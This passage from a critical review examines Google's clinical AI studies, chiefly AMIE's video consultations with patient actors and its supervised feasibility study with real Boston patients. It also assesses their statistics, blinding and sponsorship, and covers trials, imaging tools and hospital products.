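*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to video calls. The system divides the work among three components. One speaks with the patient and uses only the last five seconds of video so it can reply quickly. Another processes a longer stretch of video and keeps a list of signs such as a cough or a limp. The third updates the diagnosis and selects what to ask or examine next. In automated tests, the system replied in 2.6 seconds on average, compared with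 21.4 seconds for an earlier design.

Ten primary care physicians held consultations in the study, and another 20 rated them. Fifteen patient actors played 100 scenarios with AMIE by video, AMIE by text and a doctor by video. In the video consultations, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 98% of cases and among the doctors' in 90%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. On checklists written for each case, AMIE scored 86% for history-taking and the doctors 78%. For treatment planning, AMIE scored 79% and the doctors 67%.

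The widest gap was in observation and physical examination, where AMIE scored 74% and the doctors 47%. AMIE systematically guided actors through movements such as raising an arm, while the doctors often relied on questions. These examinations earned points on the checklists, but Nagda and colleagues say further research must show whether they are worth the patient's time and effort.

The patient actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. They preferred the doctors for building rapport and partnership, though not by a statistically significant margin. The doctors had to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, so the actors couldn't make eye contact with them or see their facial expressions. A doctor on an ordinary video call might well have a clearer advantage in rapport.

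These results partly address the objection about typed chat, because AMIE still did better when the doctors could see and hear the patient over a familiar kind of video connection. But the main study had no doctors consulting by text, so it cannot show how much typing had held them back. Only a pilot with 20 scenarios included that comparison. Video also weakened the blinding, because AMIE's synthetic voice sounded different from a doctor's.

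Nagda and colleagues say that AMIE still has trouble with fine anatomical detail, subtle emotion and rapid movements. In one consultation, an actor moved the left knee when the examination called for the right, and AMIE did not notice. In automated tests on short clips, the system scored 29% on recognising emotional state, 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement that can indicate a brain disorder. The study with actors was less likely to expose some of these weaknesses because the researchers included only conditions that an actor can portray, leaving out skin diseases, for example.

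In Google's announcement, Palepu (2026) said the result demonstrated "expert-level AI capabilities", but noted that AMIE remains a research system. The experts were primary care doctors who had an average of 4.5 years' experience after residency and worked with their cameras off.

### Actors, scripts and Google's role

Patient actors still differ from real patients when consultations move to video. The actors in the first study were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who know which details a doctor needs and are probably less likely than real patients to leave them out. Liévin and colleagues made some cases harder by writing patients who had several illnesses or withheld the truth, but a script still determined what the actor concealed. Testing AMIE with unscripted histories requires real patients, as in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic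 AI* (2026).

Because the cases are chosen in advance, AMIE and the doctors face the same patients, and raters can check their answers against a known diagnosis. But the mix of cases differs from what a clinic would see, and the researchers excluded whole areas, such as children's medicine. There are also too few cases to reliably detect rare dangers. If AMIE made a dangerous error in one of every 100 consultations, a study of 100 cases would have a 37% chance of including none.

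Google's researchers also designed the tests of their own system, choosing the comparison groups and most of the criteria. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the video study. Outside clinicians limited this influence by preparing cases and rating the consultations, usually without knowing which were AMIE's. For the disease-management study, the researchers published the details of every case and AMIE's output, but they included the doctors' output for only two cases. Readers can therefore judge AMIE's plans but cannot check most of the comparisons. Google has not released AMIE's code or model weights, citing the danger of unsupervised medical use, so outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to test AMIE on their own cases.

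## Studies with real patients and systems in use

AMIE was first tested with real patients at Healthcare Associates, a Boston primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. The practice belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which ran the study with Google. ClinicalTrialsFind's *A Prospective Cohort Study of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer's Ability*, a copy of the registry record (NCT06911398), lists the hospital as lead sponsor. Alphabet paid for the study. The March 2026 preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describes it as a single-arm feasibility study, meaning a small test, without a comparison group, of whether something can be done safely in practice.

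The AMIE in this study ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without any medical fine-tuning, unlike the model that Google had trained on invented patients. Its behaviour came from detailed instructions, which the researchers refined using clinicians' comments and practice chats with AI patients. After 50 chats with real patients the system had become too slow, so the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results combine both versions.

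### One patient's path through the study

A 45-year-old woman who has been coughing for three weeks might book an urgent care visit, which at this practice means a prompt appointment for a new complaint. She could take part in the study because she is already a patient there, speaks mainly English, uses the online portal and owns a laptop. The cough is her only complaint, and the clinic's staff have decided that it is not an emergency. The researchers first offered participants $25, then doubled the amount because recruitment was slow.

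Up to five days before her appointment, the patient joins a video call, shares her screen and starts typing to AMIE. It first asks who she is and what is wrong. Then it takes her history, choosing each question based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. In the third phase, it tries to distinguish between the leading diagnoses and summarises her story so that she can correct it. It then presents possible diagnoses, worded as topics to raise with her doctor. In the last phase, she can ask questions for as long as she likes.

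A physician watches the patient's whole chat with AMIE, with camera and microphone off. A safety stop is required if there is an immediate risk that the patient will harm herself or someone else, the chat causes her serious distress, there is a potential for clinical harm, or she asks to end it. Afterwards the physician talks to her directly and corrects anything AMIE got wrong.

The patient's primary care provider (PCP), who may be a senior doctor, a doctor in training or a nurse practitioner, receives the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also writes a management plan, but only the researchers see it. The PCP examines the patient, consults her medical record and treats her as usual.

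Eight weeks later, three physicians who have not seen AMIE's output read her chart, including any later test results and specialists' notes, and settle on a final diagnosis. Two of them then check whether AMIE had listed it. A panel of three other physicians rates AMIE's diagnoses and plan against the PCP's without knowing which are AMIE's.

### Who took part

Patients booked 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. 140 eligible people agreed by phone to take part, 114 began a session and 100 finished it. Two of those 100 did not have their appointment, which left 98 for the analysis.

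Of the 14 patients who began but did not finish, two had to leave because the conversation turned to pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded. Both had told the clinic they were coming for something else. A clinic that offered AMIE routinely would also see such patients, and could not screen them all out by asking in advance what was wrong.

The researchers excluded mental health complaints because they had not tested AMIE on them even with actors. Participants needed a computer for screen sharing, which ruled out anyone who had only a phone. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of the urgent care visits in those months, but 51% of the participants were under 50. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed much longer, because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

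### No safety stops

None of the 100 chats led to a safety stop, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If a stop is needed in a proportion *p* of chats, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.03. At that rate, physicians would have had to stop about 43 chats if all 1,452 visits had begun with one.

Chats that were not stopped could still contain mistakes. The preprint mentions three times when the supervising physician stepped in with a remark. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The version published in *The Lancet* in October reports one hallucination and five conversations in which clinical information was added, according to Hits Radio's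 *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says physicians corrected or supplemented up to six chats. The higher count in the journal version probably includes smaller additions that the preprint left out. Six in 98 is about 6%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 13%.

A PCP later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. The preprint gives the rating but not the reason. Serious distress was one of the grounds for stopping a conversation, but nobody stopped this one, perhaps because the anxiety was mild or only became clear later. A physician watching a chat on a screen can catch a dangerous statement more easily than anxiety that lasts for days afterward.

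The supervision makes the result hard to apply elsewhere. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without a doctor who watches every chat and speaks to the patient afterwards. Patients who know that a doctor is watching may also behave differently. For instance, they may be less likely to press a chatbot with something they have read online, which can change its answers. The study's official title describes AMIE's task as taking a "triage history", but clinic staff had already made the most important triage decision by screening out emergencies, so AMIE never had to send anyone to hospital.

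The preprint concludes that AMIE's conversations before urgent care visits are "safe and feasible" at such a practice. The *Lancet* version is more cautious and states that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

### Diagnoses and the answer key

AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

| Position of the final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Cases out of 98 | Share |
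|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 | about 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 | 90% |

A near match counts as correct in these figures. The two physicians who judged the matches also knew AMIE had produced the lists, and one of them, Adam Rodman, had been a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

More seriously, AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses it was judged against. PCPs could read its list before making their own diagnosis, and their notes then became part of the chart used to determine the final diagnosis. If AMIE suggested acid reflux as the cause of the woman's cough and her doctor found that convincing, reflux might be recorded in the chart and AMIE's suggestion would count as correct. A test can provide independent evidence, but in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis.

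AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such a difference could arise if doctors had followed AMIE's suggestions, or if the untested cases were common illnesses that are easy to recognise. AMIE still did well in the 46 confirmed cases, so its influence on the doctors is unlikely to explain most of its accuracy.

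The panel found no significant difference between AMIE and the PCPs in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. It rated the PCPs' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). AMIE had outperformed doctors in the studies with actors, but in this study the doctors could work in their normal way. They could examine patients and read their records, and many also had AMIE's transcript. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam expected the gaps in practicality and cost because of these advantages. For example, a doctor who can listen to a patient's chest may not need to order an X-ray. Because many of the PCPs had AMIE's transcript, the comparison does not show how they would have done without AMIE.

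The researchers tried to hide which output was which by cutting both lists of diagnoses to the same length and having Gemini put the plans into a common format. This blinding was only partly effective. They report that raters guessed the source correctly in 59% of cases, but that figure counts cases with no guess as wrong. Raters made a guess in 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

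The researchers also tracked AMIE's internal estimates during each chat. Its confidence rose over time whether or not it was approaching the right diagnosis, and higher confidence was not associated with higher accuracy. This is a problem for the idea, in the 2026 paper on hallucination that Matias co-wrote, that a model should express as much doubt as it has internally. If AMIE is as sure of its wrong diagnoses as of its right ones, users can't tell from its confidence which diagnoses are likely to be wrong, even if it reports that confidence accurately.

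### What doctors and patients thought

PCPs reported reading the transcript for 44 visits and found it helpful for preparing in 33 of them. In 25 of the 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Nobody measured whether the changes were improvements. The PCPs did not return a survey for 38 of the 98 visits, and those who found AMIE useful may have been more willing to fill one in.

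In interviews, the ten PCPs who had seen the most participants compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student. They said patients arrived with their thoughts in order, which left more time for discussing treatment. Some complained that the transcript came at a different time from their usual preparation, so they had to review the same patient twice. Schaekermann's headline that AI "could improve patient-physician relationships" fits the interviews, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much better these visits went than ordinary ones.

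Patients viewed AI more favorably after chatting with AMIE, and still did after seeing the doctor. But fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. They rated its empathy lower than did the physicians who read the transcripts. Their ratings also tended to be lower than those in earlier studies from actors, who had no medical history of their own at stake.

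### Randomised trials

In February 2026, Google announced a randomised controlled trial with Included Health, a US provider of online care. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes a plan to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare the use of AI with standard practice. An ethics board still had to approve the trial at the time. Google wrote in June that it had launched the study, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

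Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the Boston study. If patients in the AI group got the right diagnosis sooner, or needed fewer repeat visits, the reason is unlikely to be that they were younger or keener on technology. What the trial can show will depend on its size and what it measures, but Schaekermann and Chen specify neither. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2% of patients, for example, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group. A trial of a few hundred could show whether visits became shorter but would provide little evidence about rare harm. If a physician again watches every chat, the trial will test the AI and that physician together.

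A Chinese trial of another system, PreA, illustrates what such a design can find. Like AMIE, PreA questions patients before they see a doctor. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of such tools, reports that the trial randomised 2,138 people at two centres. Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes with those who had not, and patients found communication easier. The Boston study could not measure a saving like this one, of about a minute and a quarter. To achieve it, patients spent about three and a half minutes typing. The comparison also favoured PreA, because the specialists' reports on the other patients gave only age and sex, and a paper questionnaire might have achieved part of the same benefit.

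Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 consenting participants to one of five experimental AI agents that interviewed them about their symptoms. A study of that size can show which agent asks better questions, but not whether any of them would leave people better off than a phone call to their doctor, since no group did that.

### Eye screening and mammography

Google has worked with clinics on reading medical images for much longer than on conversational AI. In 2020 Beede and colleagues at Google published a field study of its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the pictures, and the system either graded them or rejected them as too poor to read. It rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly, and slow internet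 connections held up the queue. A rejected photograph could send someone with healthy eyes to a distant hospital, so some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study. The system had been very accurate in the laboratory, where it had received better pictures.

By 2026 the reported number of screenings had passed one million. Clinics would not keep using a system on that scale if it still rejected pictures and held up queues as it did at first, so the early problems were probably manageable. Like the counts in Matias's March 2025 post, this total does not measure health outcomes. Screening saves sight only if the picture is readable, the grade is correct, and the patient reaches a specialist in time for treatment.

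Breast screening raises the different problem of whether specialists act on what the AI finds. In Britain two readers normally examine each mammogram separately, and further readers settle disagreements. Google's researchers and partners in the National Health Service published two studies in *Nature Cancer* in 2026 on AI in this process. Matias's figure of 25% of interval cancers comes from this collaboration. Researchers have to get such a figure from old scans, by checking whether the AI marks the earlier mammogram as suspicious.

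The studies also found that readers distrusted the AI. If they accepted only half of its correct marks, the gain would shrink from 25 in every 100 interval cancers to 12 or 13. Telling them to trust it more is risky, because they would also accept more of its false alarms and recall more healthy women for further tests. Readers need to know when the AI is likely to be right, and they can learn that only if someone tells them whether its earlier marks were correct.

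### Products for hospitals

Hospitals began using Google's language models for paperwork before AMIE was used with real patients. HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital company, tried Med-PaLM 2 and MedLM for the reports nurses give each other when shifts change, and for drafting notes from doctors' conversations in emergency departments. A handoff report that leaves out an allergy can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. A nurse or doctor can check the draft, which seems to make this work less risky than diagnosis, but an omission is harder to notice than a false statement. The public evidence for these uses came mainly from pilots and customers' accounts of them. It showed that staff could work with the tools, but a hospital deciding whether to buy them would want to know how many errors reached patients with and without the software.

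Hughes (2026), in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*, reported in November on a newer Google product, a platform of AI agents that automates clinical and administrative tasks. Google promotes its ability to work with other companies' tools. That is useful to a hospital with dozens of separate systems, but it isn't evidence that the platform improves patients' health. An agent that can act in those systems also leaves less time to catch a mistake than one that only drafts text, because an order with a wrong dose may be on its way to the pharmacy before a doctor reads it.

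*Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Google launched MedGemma 2 in December, an open model trained to interpret health records and medical literature. Developers can build their own clinical tools on it, so much of the testing will fall to them. By contrast, Google keeps AMIE's code private.

In the wider field, a 2026 review of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration found that only three, or about 0.2%, had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Most medical devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale, which it can usually do without tracking patient outcomes.
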